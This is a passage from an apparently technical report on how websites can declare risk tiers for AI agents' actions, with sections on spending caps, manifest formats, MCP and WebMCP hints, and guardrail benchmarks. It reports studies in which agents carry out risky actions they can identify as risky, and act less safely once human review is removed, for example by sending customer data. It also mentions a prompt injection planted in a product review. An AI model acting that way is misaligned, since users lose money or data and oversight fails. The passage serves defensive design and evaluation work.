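Asking before every purchase is tedious, and Waghmare and Sufi's policy allows a pre-approved budget instead for some actions. Suppose a user lets the agent place orders of up to $10 without asking. If the agent gets stuck in a loop and places fifty $9 orders, it spends $450 without exceeding the limit on any order. A tier based on a single call can't catch this, whether the tier is fixed or computed from the call's arguments.

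The remedy is a running total. Let $x$ be the price of the new order, $L$ the limit per order, $S$ the amount already spent that day, and $B$ the daily budget. The order may go ahead without the user only if

$$x \le L \quad \text{and} \quad S + x \le B.$$

With a limit of $10 and a budget of $50, five orders totaling $45 go through. The sixth would bring the total to $54, so the agent has to ask.

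*APEX* (2026), a design for agents that pay for access to web APIs, uses a daily limit of this kind. The limit counts only completed payments. In its tests, the spending policy reduced total spending by 27.3%, or $150, but only 52.8% of requests succeeded because the policy blocked those that exceeded the budget. A cap like this reliably stops a runaway agent, but it applies whether or not a payment is useful, so a budget that is too small will stop the task halfway.

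Counting can fail when requests arrive together. Suppose the agent has spent $36 of its $50 budget and sends two $9 orders at the same moment. If the software checks both before recording either, both pass because each would bring the total to only $45, and the agent ends up spending $54. *AESP* (2026), a payment protocol for agents, prevents this by checking and reserving the amount in a single step, with no other request processed in between. It can also require a review of the first payment an agent makes under a policy, and reject a payment that would leave too little in the account. If several policies apply, however, a payment needs the approval of only one, so a user who adds a strict policy but forgets to remove a generous one is still exposed to any payment the generous one permits.

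Small actions can add up to a large one even when no money is involved. Deleting saved addresses one at a time has the same result as deleting them all at once, and reading customer records one by one amounts to exporting them. Hsu and colleagues include velocity caps, which limit how fast or how often an agent can act, among the controls a bank can place on an agent's tools.

A shop can count only the orders placed with it. If an agent spends $9 at each of fifty shops, the $450 total is visible only in the agent runtime or to whoever processes the payments.

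### Harmless steps in a harmful order

Some steps that are fine on their own are dangerous in combination. Changing a delivery address and ordering a lamp are both ordinary requests, but if an agent changes the address to a stranger's and then orders the lamp, it will be sent to the stranger. A user who approves the order based on its price may never see the new address.

One response is to assess an action together with its history. Yang defines AgentTrust's evaluator as a function of the proposed action and everything that came before it. The evaluator returns a risk level, a verdict, a confidence score between 0 and 1, and an explanation. Such an evaluator could give an order a higher risk level when it follows an address change.

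A developer can't list every dangerous sequence. The shop's eight operations already form 64 ordered pairs and 512 ordered triples, counting repeats, and most of them are harmless. It is easier to check the state that the earlier step left behind. For example, the shop could raise an order to critical if the delivery address has changed since the user last confirmed it. That rule needs no record of the steps, and it also works when the change happened last week or came from a different agent. Zhang and colleagues have a category for effects that depend on outside conditions in this way, such as logging into a bank from a foreign country, which triggers extra checks.

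The shop can apply such a rule only to actions on its own site. If the agent reads an order history at the pharmacy and posts it in a review elsewhere, neither site can detect both steps. Hsu and colleagues describe the same difficulty inside a single bank, where one agent may retrieve data, another may prepare a transaction and a third may submit it, but none can do all three. They recommend assigning an action class to the combined result and testing the agents as one system.

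### How far people agree on the answers

A procedure is useful only if two people who follow it usually reach the same tier. Nobody appears to have tested this with developers grading their own sites, but several studies have measured how much people agree about actions in apps they didn't build.

Zhang and colleagues' study is the most detailed. Their final list of ten general categories and 35 specific ones covers the user's intent, the effects on the interface, the user and other people, reversibility and what undoing leaves behind, repetition, dependence on outside conditions, whether anyone can verify that the action worked, and how long the impact lasts. They then asked 15 participants to record actions in common apps that users wouldn't want an AI agent to perform on its own, which produced 250 recordings.

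Trained annotators rated the impact of each action by how much control they would want over it. Minimal meant an agent could go ahead without asking, moderate meant the annotator would want to confirm or see a summary first, and significant meant they would want to do it themselves. Of the 209 complete recordings, they rated 26.8% minimal, 49.3% moderate and 23.9% significant. A different group had picked out these actions as unsuitable for an unsupervised agent, yet the annotators thought more than a quarter of them needed no confirmation.

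Two annotators labelled each action independently, and their agreement varied widely by category:

| What they judged | Same answer |
|---|---|
| Overall impact | 95.0% |
| What undoing leaves behind | 90.5% |
| Impact on other people | 77.9% |
| Impact on the user | 69.4% |
| Reversibility | 55.5% |

The 95.0% agreement on overall impact isn't corrected for chance. The team also labelled samples from two older collections of mostly browsing and searching, and roughly 85% of the actions across all three sets had minimal impact. If the 95.0% covers the whole pool, annotators could have agreed on most actions by choosing the most common answer. Zhang and colleagues also report that annotators sometimes agreed on the categories but disagreed about whether the impact was moderate or significant.

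The low figure for reversibility matters more for the five questions, since one of them depends on reversibility. The annotators worked from screenshots and a task description, which don't usually show how long a customer has to cancel or whether support staff can restore an account. The shop's developer can look up both, which is one reason to expect better agreement from people who know the site, though this is an untested guess.

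*Agent-Initiated Interaction in Phone UI Automation* (2025) examined the narrower question of whether an agent needs to consult the user at a given step. Two annotators judged the same 200 recorded tasks and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.64, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The study calls this moderate. When both annotators thought the agent should consult the user, the messages they wrote for it always meant the same thing, so people seem to disagree more about when an agent should interrupt than about what it should say.

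The wording of a tool's description seems to affect how consistently AI models rate its risk. Li and colleagues had three models rate every tool in two collections, and all three gave the same level for 84.4% of the tools in one but only 45.7% in the other. The researchers attribute the difference to the descriptions, which are standardised in the first collection and more varied and abstract in the second. Even when the models agree with each other, people may not agree with them. A human expert who checked 150 tools without seeing the labels matched them exactly in 60.0% of cases and came within one level in 77.3%.

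Zheng and colleagues let annotators press a button when they couldn't tell what it would do, and then revise the label. Three reviewers checked the results. A developer can do the same more safely on a test copy of the site by placing an order, trying to cancel it at each stage, and noting when the cancel button disappears.

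## How a website declares the tier to an agent

Once the shop's developer has chosen the tiers, agents need a way to read them before acting. The shop can publish them all in a manifest, a file at a known address that lists its operations and the rules for using them. It can also give each operation an annotation, a field that describes how the operation behaves.

### A manifest for three operations

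A short manifest for the household shop could look like this. Most of its fields have a counterpart in at least one published format, but the manifest as a whole doesn't follow any of them.

```toml
manifest_version = "1"
keep_for_minutes = 60
missing_tier = "critical"

[[operation]]
name = "search_products"
does = "Finds products by keyword and price."
call = "POST /agent/search"
tier = "none"
data = "public"
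ask_first = "no"

[[operation]]
name = "place_order"
does = "Buys everything in the cart and charges the saved card."
call = "POST /agent/orders"
tier = "high"
data = "personal"
permission = "orders:create"
ask_first = "confirm"
show_user = ["items", "total", "delivery address"]
max_total_usd = 500
undo_with = "cancel_order"
undo_free_minutes = 60

[[operation]]
name = "delete_account"
does = "Erases the login, order history and saved details for good."
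call = "POST /agent/account/delete"
tier = "critical"
data = "personal"
permission = "account:delete"
ask_first = "confirm and log in again"
show_user = ["account name", "open orders"]
```

The example uses TOML, a plain-text format for configuration files. Muñoz Gamarra chose it for AICP because people can read and edit it more easily than JSON, the format most programs use to exchange data. The three lines at the top apply to the whole file. They give its version, how long an agent may reuse a saved copy, and the tier to assume for any operation that lacks one. The other fields describe single operations:

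| Field | What the agent learns from it |
|---|---|
| `name`, `does` | Which operation this is and what it does, so that the model can match it to the user's request |
| `call` | Where to send the request and with which HTTP method |
| `tier` | How much harm the operation could do |
| `data` | How private the information involved is |
| `permission` | What the user must have granted to the agent beforehand |
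| `ask_first` | Whether the user must approve this particular call or log in again |
| `show_user` | What the user must see before approving |
| `max_total_usd` | The largest order the shop accepts from an agent |
| `undo_with`, `undo_free_minutes` | Which operation reverses this one, and how long that costs nothing |

The `ask_first` field is separate from the tier because sites define "high" differently, and the agent still needs to know whether to ask. The `show_user` field guards against the hijacked delivery address, because a user who has to look at the address may notice that it belongs to a stranger.

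Suppose the user asks for a white lamp under $50:

1. The agent runtime requests the manifest before it opens any of the shop's pages.
2. It checks that it supports this version of the format.
3. It reads the list and drops every operation for which it has no permission. If the user never granted `account:delete`, the model doesn't even see that the operation exists.
4. It finds that the search has the tier "none" and needs no approval, so it searches.
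5. Once the lamp is in the cart, it finds that placing the order is high-risk. It shows the user the lamp, the price and the address, and sends the order only after the user approves.

### Finding the file

This works only if agents know where to look, and the proposals use different addresses. AICP's file belongs at `/.well-known/agent-interface.toml`, in the folder that web convention reserves for files of this kind. Jernalczyk puts AgentManifest's JSON file at `/.well-known/agent.json`. The A2WF Community Group is drafting a policy file named `siteai.json` and wants it at the root of the site, where sites also keep `robots.txt`, the file that lists what search engines may crawl. Each proposal also permits alternative addresses, so an agent that supported all three might try seven addresses before concluding that a site has no manifest.

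A site can reduce this guessing by giving the agent the manifest's address. In AICP, the server can include the address in a Link header when it responds to a request for any ordinary page. All three proposals also let a site put the address in a page's HTML, but the agent then has to download and read the page first. A2WF also lets a site list the address in `robots.txt`.

One public file may not suit every user. Muñoz Gamarra suggests a general manifest for anyone and a more specific one after login. In his example, an anonymous agent sees only the product search. After the user logs in, it also sees actions for listing and cancelling orders. The shop could use this to hide refunds from a customer who has never bought anything.

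### What the manifest formats can express

AICP comes closest to the example above. Each operation has a tier, a data sensitivity label, the permissions it needs and a confirmation rule, which can include the reason for asking and the wording of the confirmation. Each operation also has a type, and the main types for actions are `prepare_action` for holding a booking, `commit_action` for buying a ticket and `destructive_action` for cancelling a subscription. In Muñoz Gamarra's samples, these match the medium, high and critical tiers, so the type adds little for a careful site. But software can use it to catch errors, since a `destructive_action` with a low tier is almost certainly a mistake.

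He hopes web frameworks will generate the manifest. A developer would write the tier in the code, directly above the function that carries out the operation, and the framework would copy it into the manifest. Whoever next changes the function would then see the tier.

In AgentManifest, an operation has a tier and a consent rule, and one or more separate "bindings" describe how to carry it out, such as through an ordinary page, a web API or a hosted checkout. An order therefore has the same tier whether the agent fills in the checkout page or calls the API. A critical operation must also have `stateChange` and `requiresConsent` set to true, so a manifest validator could reject a payment that a site has labelled critical but described as changing nothing.

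A2WF's `siteai.json` doesn't grade risk. It lists permissions under three headings (reading, acting and private data), and each has a required `allowed` flag and an optional `humanVerification` flag. The shop's entry for buying might be:

```json
"checkout": { "allowed": true, "humanVerification": true }
```

The two flags allow three useful settings: forbidden, allowed with a human check, and allowed without one. The shop has five treatments, so three settings are too few. The file can list the checks that the site accepts, such as an email confirmation or a code by text message, but the list covers the whole site. The shop therefore can't ask for a simple approval before an order and a code before an account deletion.

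The draft's list of actions includes checkout, cancelling an order and posting a review, but not changing an address or deleting an account. The shop could add a `deleteAccount` entry that forbids the action, but agents must ignore entries they don't recognise, so the prohibition might have no effect. It would be safer to set the file's general access rule to "restricted", which denies by default. The only risk scale in the file is an optional field for the EU AI Act's classes, from "minimal" to "unacceptable", which takes one value for the whole site.

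A2WF's advantage is that a site can explicitly prohibit an operation. If a site leaves an operation out of an AICP or AgentManifest file, an agent may still find the button on the page and click it. An agent that conforms to A2WF must fetch the site's A2WF file before it does anything other than read, and must treat `"allowed": false` as a prohibition.

Another proposed file, `agent-permissions.json`, is aimed more directly at agents that click. It has rules for page elements as well as actions, so a site could forbid agents to press a particular button without offering them any operations to call.

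### Four hints in the Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced, is a widely used way to connect AI models to outside programs. A program that supports it offers the model a list of tools, which correspond to operations here. Since a revision of March 2025, each tool can have four yes-or-no annotations. *MCP Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* (2026), a blog post about how a coding agent uses them, summarises them as follows:

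| Annotation | Meaning when true | Default |
|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool doesn't modify its environment | false |
| `destructiveHint` | Its changes destroy something and don't merely add to what is there | true |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the call with the same values is safe | false |
| `openWorldHint` | It deals with outside parties, beyond a closed system | true |

MCP has an annotation for destructive operations. The blog post turns MCP's annotation hints into a rough risk scale. A read-only tool is low-risk, and the agent may run it without asking. A tool that makes destructive changes is high-risk.

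This works less well for a shop than for a coding agent. Applying the definitions to five of the shop's operations gives these values:

| Operation | Read-only | Destructive | Idempotent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search products | yes | no | yes |
| Add to cart | no | no | no |
| Place and pay for an order | no | no | no |
| Change delivery address | no | yes | yes |
| Delete the account | no | yes | yes |

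The three hints have the same values for paying for an order as for adding an item to the cart, because both actions add something and neither destroys anything. They also have the same values for changing the address as for deleting the account, because both actions replace or remove what was there, and doing either twice has no further effect. An agent that relied on these hints would be more careful when correcting a postcode than when making a $500 purchase.

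The fourth hint, which covers dealings with outside parties, can't stand in for financial risk. It might distinguish placing an order from adding an item to a cart, since an order involves a bank and a courier, but it also applies to a search of the public web.

The protocol's developers know that four hints may be too few. In March 2026, the Model Context Protocol (2026) project reported on its blog that there were five proposals for new annotations. The charter of its Tool Annotations Interest Group gives the number as six (Model Context Protocol). The group's job is to assess the existing hints and the proposals together, including whether a tool should be able to supply annotations while it runs. This would let a shop describe an order according to what is in the cart.

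### The hints in WebMCP

WebMCP borrows the idea of tools from MCP but works inside the browser. A page's scripts register the tools when the page loads, and the browser makes them available to an agent. Chrome for Developers (2026) lists the main drawback for discovery, that an agent has to visit the site to learn whether it has any tools. Users and auditors have no file to read in advance, and the tools may differ from page to page.

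An early version of the Web Machine Learning Community Group's *WebMCP* had no annotations. The software company Webfuse's summary of the March 2026 draft includes `readOnlyHint` in the definition of a tool. By June, InfoQ (2026) was also describing `untrustedContentHint`, which marks output that may contain text from outsiders, such as product search results that include user reviews.

WebMCP has no annotation for destructive operations in particular. The WebMCP group did consider a broader one, since its chair, Kostiainen (2026), listed "Hint for reversible or consequential actions" among the topics of its 14 May meeting. In security guidance updated on 1 September, Chrome for Developers (2026) now tells developers to set `consequentialHint` to true for high-stakes or non-reversible actions, such as booking travel or transferring money. The agent or browser can then ask the user to confirm.

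For a shop, this hint is more useful than MCP's `destructiveHint` because it covers payments. Together with `readOnlyHint`, it gives the shop a three-step scale. Searching is read-only, adding to the cart is neither read-only nor consequential, and paying and deleting the account are consequential. The shop still can't tell the agent that deleting the account needs fresh proof of identity while paying for a lamp needs only approval.

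It isn't clear how far the browser supports the new hint. Chromium (2026), the open-source code on which Chrome is built, defines which annotations the developer tools can display. These include the read-only and untrusted-content hints and a marker for forms declared with an "autosubmit" attribute, but nothing for consequential actions. The developer tools may not yet have been updated to match the guidance.

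A separate proposal to the group would come much closer to a risk tier. It would add a `humanInTheLoopHint` with four values:

- "none" for tools that can run unattended
- "notify" for tools that can run as long as the user learns of it
- "review" for tools whose result the user should see before it becomes final
- "confirm" for tools that need explicit approval

These nearly match the shop's treatments, apart from fresh proof of identity. Chrome's guidance doesn't include this hint.

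None of the hints describes how private a tool's output is. Chrome's guidance acknowledges that a read-only tool such as `getFavoriteProducts` can reveal information about the user, but it recommends restricting which other websites can reach the tool. The user's own agent still gets no warning that the shop's order history is more sensitive than its catalogue.

### Changing the declaration on a live page

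A page's scripts register its WebMCP tools, so the page can also change them. According to W3C's minutes for 25 June 2026, the group discussed a music app whose "remove from queue" tool makes no sense while the queue is empty. One of the specification's editors pointed out that the page can withdraw a tool and register it again in a new form. The shop could do the same with its "cancel order" tool when the free hour ends, registering it again with `consequentialHint` set to true. A participant familiar with Gemini in Chrome said that Gemini resends all the tools to the model at every planning step, so an agent that works this way should receive the updated tool at its next step.

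A tool can also ask the user for input after the agent has called it. Chrome's guidance refers to a function for this called `requestUserInteraction()`. In June, according to W3C's *WebML CG Teleconference* (2026), the group was replacing it with `requestUserInput()` and agreed to start with an "interactive" mode, in which the page deals with the user directly. Two other modes remain under discussion. In one, the agent's own software would show the user a form. In the other, the user would open a separate web address, so that a password or card number never passes through the agent.

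This works well for rules based on price, because the shop has the order total by then. It could let a $10 order through and ask about a $400 one, which a yes-or-no hint can't do. But the agent doesn't know in advance that the shop will ask, so it can't plan for it. If the agent is working overnight and the shop asks for approval at 3 a.m., the order waits until the user wakes up. An agent that had read the hint could have asked the user the evening before.

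Some declarations sit in the HTML itself. WebMCP lets developers turn an ordinary form into a tool by adding annotations to it. VOIX, a research framework, adds a tool tag, which describes an operation, and a context tag, which gives the agent the current state of the page, such as the contents of the cart. The tool tag could hold a tier as another attribute, and the context tag could supply the total needed to compute a tier.

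### When a value is missing

Developers forget fields, and old files lack fields that came later. A format's default then decides how an agent treats the operation, and the formats differ widely:

| Format | What a site can declare for one operation | What an agent assumes if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| AICP | One of four tiers | High risk |
| AgentManifest | One of four tiers | The draft gives no rule |
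| A2WF | Allowed or not, with an optional human check | No human check |
| MCP | Four yes-or-no hints | The tool changes things, destroys things, isn't safe to repeat and deals with outsiders |
| WebMCP | Read-only and consequential hints, among others | Not read-only, and presumably not consequential |

Suppose the shop adds an operation that merges two customer accounts, and the developer writes only its name and description. In MCP, the agent would correctly treat it as destructive. In AICP, it would be high-risk, so the agent would probably ask the user. But if the merge can't be undone, it belongs in the critical tier, and the agent would skip that tier's stricter check. The sample manifest above uses "critical" for this reason.

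A2WF takes the most permissive approach. The specification describes checkout as an action that typically needs human verification, but the flag that requires it is false by default. A shop that writes only `"checkout": { "allowed": true }` therefore tells agents they may buy things without asking anyone. A site-wide setting can require human verification for every action, but it is also off by default.

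WebMCP treats a tool without `readOnlyHint` as one that may change something, which is a cautious default. But Chrome's guidance tells developers to turn on `consequentialHint` for serious actions, which implies that a tool without it isn't serious. If the shop's developer forgets it, the agent sees the same hints for paying for an order as for adding a lamp to the cart.

A rough calculation shows why the cautious default usually wins. Let $p$ be the chance that an unlabelled operation would do harm if it ran unattended, $H$ the loss if it does, and $A$ the cost to the user of one needless question. Asking by default is the better choice if

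$$pH > (1-p)A.$$

If a harmful call costs the user $100 and a needless question takes ten cents' worth of attention, asking is worthwhile once about one in a thousand unlabelled operations is harmful. This assumes the user reads every question, which becomes less likely as the number of questions grows. A site therefore can't leave everything unlabelled and rely on the default to keep its users safe.

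The default also affects which mistakes developers notice. If a product search lacks `readOnlyHint`, an agent may keep asking for permission to search until users complain and the developer adds the hint. *MCP Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* states the principle as "silence is treated as risk". Under A2WF, a forgotten flag leads to fewer interruptions, so the shop may learn of the mistake only when someone disputes a purchase.

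Most sites today have no manifest, so agents need a default for that case. Jernalczyk tells agents to keep using the site as usual but not to assume that unsupported actions are safe. Muñoz Gamarra lets the agent fall back on other descriptions of the site and finally on its pages, but says it shouldn't attempt high-impact actions without a manifest or "a trusted alternative". Read strictly, this rule would stop agents from buying anything on nearly every website, so a runtime would probably have to accept the user's approval as the alternative.

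### Where standardisation and adoption stand

Like AICP and AgentManifest, A2WF isn't a finished standard. The group behind it started on 29 March 2026 as a community group of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops many of the web's standards. Anyone can propose such a group, and its reports aren't W3C standards.

WebMCP also comes from a W3C community group, but it has much more support. Its editors work for Google and Microsoft, and in June 2026 the group was preparing to hand it to a working group, which can develop formal standards. That month the group asked W3C's specialists in architecture, privacy and security to review it. None of the three had formally responded by the group's meeting on 20 August, according to W3C's minutes. At that meeting, the group agreed to add an annotation for tools meant only for debugging, so the list of annotations is still changing.

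The architecture review has exposed a disagreement about the whole approach. W3C TAG's *Incubation* (2026), the Technical Architecture Group's public record of the review, notes that the team behind Safari's browser engine opposes WebMCP, while Mozilla has shown interest and is working with Google on changes. Some reviewers would prefer richer HTML, which would help people who use screen readers as well as agents. One of them said in September that the layer for permissions is still missing. On 26 October, the reviewers said that they saw the value of WebMCP but hadn't reached a consensus. They were concerned, among other things, that users might not know which tools a page offers without asking the agent. The same would be true of the risk hints, which a person looking at the page wouldn't see.

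Sites can already test WebMCP with real visitors through a Chrome origin trial, which lets registered sites use an experimental feature for a limited time. According to *WebMCP* (2026), a page by the website-auditing company Lumar, the trial covers Chrome versions 149 to 156, and a setting in Microsoft Edge turns the feature on.

WebMCP tools can be registered millions of times even if few sites use them, because a single page can register several tools every time someone opens it. Dominic Farolino, one of WebMCP's main contacts at Google, reported in August that scripts in the trial had registered tools about 172 million times, compared with about 20,000 registrations through HTML forms. Yet Lumar cites a July survey that found almost no sites using WebMCP outside demonstrations. A developer working on Shopify's shops told the architecture reviewers that he was deploying WebMCP to a large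 number of them, with tools for searching the catalogue and managing orders. One such platform could account for a great many registrations while most of the web has none.

The registrations include tools with no hints, so they don't show how often sites declare risk. Farolino's main arguments for WebMCP are accuracy, speed and cost. He cites developers' tests in which agents using it were four to five times faster than agents operating the page. A shop can get that speed without filling in any risk hints, so agents will often find tools that have a name and a description but no declared risk.

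## Whether an agent can infer the tier for itself

When an operation has no declared tier, an agent has to infer one. Its own model can do this while planning, or the runtime can pass each proposed action to a guardrail model, a separate model that checks actions before they run. If either approach worked reliably, sites would have little reason to publish tiers.

### Facts that aren't on the page

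Two shops might use the same checkout template. At one, the "Checkout" button opens a summary, and the shop charges the customer only after they press a second button. At the other, "Checkout" charges the saved card. The pages look alike and share their code. The difference is in a program on each shop's server, which the agent can't read.

Zheng and colleagues, who built WebGuard, describe a guardrail's job as a function

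$$f(S, A, R) \rightarrow y,$$

where $S$ is the current state of the page, $A$ is the proposed action, $R$ is the set of tier definitions and $y$ is the resulting tier. Both shops supply the same $S$ and $A$, so the function gives both buttons the same tier, and one of the answers is wrong. If a share $q$ of these look-alike buttons charge the card, a guardrail that reads only the page has an error rate of at least

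$$\min(q,\ 1-q).$$

With $q = 0.3$, the agent gets at least 30% of these buttons wrong. It could catch every payment by treating them all as payments, but would then interrupt the user needlessly at the 70% that aren't payments.

A more capable model can't get below this limit by reading the same page more carefully, but it can use other sources. It might read the shop's help pages or cancellation terms, or have information about a famous shop from its training. Reading those pages takes extra steps, and the terms may be vague or out of date. The agent could find out by pressing the button, but by then the shop may have charged the card.

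A rule that is correct in general can fail in a particular state. In a draft list of tools for Git, a program that developers use to track versions of their files, Waghmare and Sufi graded saving a new version as fully reversible. The documented undo command worked in ordinary cases, but it didn't restore everything when Git was in the middle of merging two versions. Similarly, a shop's help page may say that customers can cancel an order, but that may no longer be true once the warehouse has started to pack it.

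Sometimes there isn't enough evidence to grade a tool. When Sufi reviewed a sample of 150 tools with suggestions from an AI model, two stayed unrated because too little was known about how they worked. Both belonged to the payments company Stripe. One sets up a payment recipient and the other converts currency, so a wrong grade for either could be expensive.

The text on a page can also mislead an agent. A shop might label the button that places the order "Continue" because the designer liked the word. A stranger's review might contain a prompt injection telling the agent that the next button is harmless, and a guardrail that reads the same page would read the injection too.

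*Building the Web for Agents* (Schultze, Schoenfeld and colleagues, 2025) concludes that websites should define which operations are critical for safety. It argues that an online bank needs different approval steps from a news article, and that companies providing agents can't reliably work out such rules from outside. In a three-day hackathon, 16 developers were able to build quickly with the paper's framework, VOIX. The researchers didn't test whether agents acted more safely, so the paper has no experimental evidence for leaving safety rules to the site.

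### How well models grade real buttons

WebGuard is the most direct test of inferred tiers on websites. Trained annotators each had up to an hour to search a website, starting from its homepage, for every action that changes something. If a button worked only after a form was complete, they filled in the form first. They labelled each action SAFE, LOW or HIGH.

The collection contains 4,939 actions from 193 websites in 22 domains. The published counts are 1,108 HIGH, 2,284 LOW and 1,564 SAFE, which add up to 4,956. The difference of 17 is too small to affect the results.

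Zheng and colleagues used 1,982 actions to train their own guardrails and divided the rest into four test sets:

| Test set | What is new compared with the training data | Actions | Websites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-tail | Websites with few visitors | 143 | 15 |
| Cross-domain | All social and entertainment sites | 1,669 | 39 |
| Cross-website | Other sites in familiar domains | 650 | 35 |
| Cross-action | Other actions, chosen at random from the remaining data | 495 | 102 |

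A model had to choose a tier using the tier definitions and the page, which it received either as a screenshot with a box around the relevant element or as text from the accessibility tree and HTML. The researchers first tested existing models zero-shot, with instructions but no training on WebGuard. They then fine-tuned small open models on labelled examples.

The most important measure here is recall on HIGH actions, the share of truly HIGH actions that the model labels HIGH. These are the results from screenshots:

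| Model | Long-tail | Cross-domain | Cross-website | Cross-action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 14.0% | 22.3% | 21.1% | 20.2% |
| GPT-4o | 24.0% | 39.0% | 47.5% | 42.0% |
| o3 | 31.2% | 38.7% | 50.8% | 41.4% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40.0% | 38.1% | 51.2% | 46.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 64.0% | 66.3% | 79.5% | 78.2% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, fine-tuned | 86.0% | 66.8% | 90.2% | 83.2% |

The paper's detailed results don't quite support the claim in its abstract that even frontier models reach less than 60% accuracy and less than 60% recall on HIGH actions. GPT-4o-mini exceeded 60% recall in seven of its eight tests across screenshots and text. When o3 worked from text, it graded about 62% of all test actions correctly, if each action counts equally.

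However, GPT-4o-mini recognised only 6.5% to 22.0% of LOW actions from screenshots, depending on the test set. It probably labelled many LOW actions HIGH, which would explain why it identified so many of the real HIGH actions but had poor overall accuracy. A user who relied on it might have to approve each item the agent added to the cart.

o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking, which reason at length before answering, were usually more accurate overall than comparable models that don't, but they tended to miss more HIGH actions.

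Fine-tuning helped much more, raising the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a small model, from 37% to 80% and its recall on HIGH actions from 20% to 76%. A version less than half the size did almost as well. Both were weakest on social and entertainment sites, where the larger one still missed a third of HIGH actions. The 90.2% for new sites in familiar domains is probably a better guide for a household shop, which resembles the training data more closely. Zheng and colleagues consider none of these guardrails reliable enough to deploy.

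Their error analysis includes a real "Checkout" button that the model labelled HIGH, although it only took the user to the next step of a booking, where they could still go back. The model also labelled a checkbox in a US passport application LOW, even though ticking it committed the applicant to nothing. Both labels overestimate the risk, which only leads to a needless question. But a model that relies on a button's wording could just as easily underestimate the risk of a "Continue" button that places an order.

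All the models in these tests date from 2025 or earlier, and nobody appears to have published WebGuard results for 2026 models. Newer models may do considerably better, so the zero-shot figures shouldn't be taken as a current failure rate.

*OSGuard* (Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan, 2026) describes a more recent, similar test on desktop programs. Guardrail models received the user's instruction, the current screen and a proposed action, and had to classify the action as allowed, unrelated to the task or unsafe. The best model agreed with the human label in 79.9% of 324 examples, but it did much worse on actions from tasks where the researchers had added a hazard.

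They also tested guardrails on 45 complete tasks with added hazards, such as decoy files or protected settings. Every task could be completed safely. Without a guardrail, the agent finished 28 tasks safely and 17 unsafely. With the best guardrail, it finished 28 safely and 15 unsafely. So a guardrail that grades four out of five isolated actions correctly may prevent very few of the failures during a complete task.

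### Ten risky actions in a row

An agent that shops every week will take many high-risk actions. If a guardrail has recall $r$ and its errors are independent, the chance that it misses at least one of $n$ such actions is

$$1 - r^n.$$

For ten actions, this gives:

| Recall on high-risk actions | Chance of at least one miss in ten |
|---|---|
| 0.76 | 94% |
| 0.95 | 40% |
| 0.99 | 10% |
| 0.999 | 1% |

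The first row uses the fine-tuned WebGuard model's overall recall. Even 95% recall leaves a large chance that at least one action gets through unchecked.

In practice, the errors are unlikely to be independent. A guardrail that misclassifies one shop's order button will probably do so again next week, so misses would affect fewer users, but affect them repeatedly. The average number of misses stays the same, at $10(1-r)$, or 2.4 for a recall of 0.76.

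A miss also isn't the same as harm. If the user wanted the lamp and the agent orders the right one, nothing goes wrong when the guardrail fails to ask. Suppose that 2% of an agent's high-risk actions are mistakes, that the guardrail misses mistaken actions as often as correct ones, and that the user stops every mistake they are asked about. With a recall of 0.76, the chance that at least one mistake gets through in ten actions is

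$$1 - (1 - 0.02 \times 0.24)^{10} \approx 4.7\%.$$

Without a guardrail, it would be about 18%, so an imperfect guardrail is well worth having for lamp orders. For actions like deleting an account, one serious mistake for roughly every twenty users who let their agents take ten such actions would still be far too many.

### From recognising a risk to avoiding it

If the agent's own model infers the tier, it must also act on its conclusion. *LM Agents May Fail to Act on Their Own Risk Knowledge* tests these abilities separately. The researchers ran agents in ToolEmu, a test environment in which a language model simulates the responses of 311 tools. They collected 934 runs and kept 328 distinct ones in which an agent did something risky. They turned each of these runs into three tests:

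- In the knowledge test, a model read a short, general description of the situation and the action, and said whether the action was risky.
- In the identification test, it answered the same question after reading the actual record of the run.
- In the execution test, it took over just before the risky action and had to continue the task. It passed only if a language model acting as judge gave it the highest safety score.

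The researchers also tried two remedies in the execution test. One was to add safety guidelines to the agent's instructions. The other was a verifier, a separate call to the same model that criticised each proposed action before it ran. To help the verifier, another call first summarised the run in general terms. The table gives pass rates for four of the models:

| Model | Knowledge | Identification | Execution | Execution with guidelines | Execution with verifier |
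|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.7% | 88.4% | 18.3% | 55.2% | 79.6% |
| GPT-4o | 99.7% | 81.1% | 9.1% | 53.6% | 72.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.4% | 88.4% | 15.6% | 69.2% | 78.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 98.8% | 78.4% | 4.9% | 16.5% | 45.4% |

The drop from the second column to the third is the most striking result. A model can identify a risky action in another agent's run and then take a similar action itself.

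The figures exaggerate the gap, though. Every case in the first two tests was risky, so a model that always answered "yes" would have scored 100%. The execution tests came from runs in which an agent had already gone wrong, so they are weak evidence of how often agents act safely in ordinary use. The comparison between remedies is more informative because it uses the same cases for each. A second look at each action improved every model in the table, and helpfulness scores changed little compared with the guidelines alone.

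For a shop, telling the agent's model that an order is high-risk may therefore not be enough. The runtime can stop the order even if the model ignores the tier, but it needs a tier to do so.

The models in that study date from 2023 to early 2025. Shang, Androna and colleagues (2026) ran a related test, *AURA-Eval*, on 20 models, including newer ones such as GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They made its 1,249 test cases from 157 recorded runs in which a risk arose without any attack, changing one feature at a time, such as how many people an action affects or whether anyone can reverse it.

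The agent could do what the user asked without causing harm in some cases but not in others. In the shop, one unsafe request might be to delete an old account that still holds an unspent gift voucher. Deleting the account would lose the voucher, so the agent should stop and tell the user about it.

The leading models acted unsafely in 5.4% to 7.4% of cases with a safe route and in 26.8% to 40.0% of cases without one. General open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, did so in 12.0% to 21.5% of cases with a safe route and 57.9% to 82.6% without one. Stronger models did better, but they still often carried out a request when they should have stepped in.

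Removing human oversight had a particularly large effect. When Shang and colleagues removed the chance for someone to review an action before it took effect, models behaved unsafely in 45 of 86 cases they had previously handled safely. In one scenario, models at first withheld customers' personal data, but sent it once the user had approved sharing in advance and was no longer available. Agents may therefore be least careful when nobody is there to correct them, which is a concern for anyone who lets one shop overnight.

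Language models judged these results, and their judgments of whether an action was safe matched human labels in 78.6% of a validation sample. Only 40 of the 157 original runs concerned the web or finance, so the exact rates may not apply to shops.

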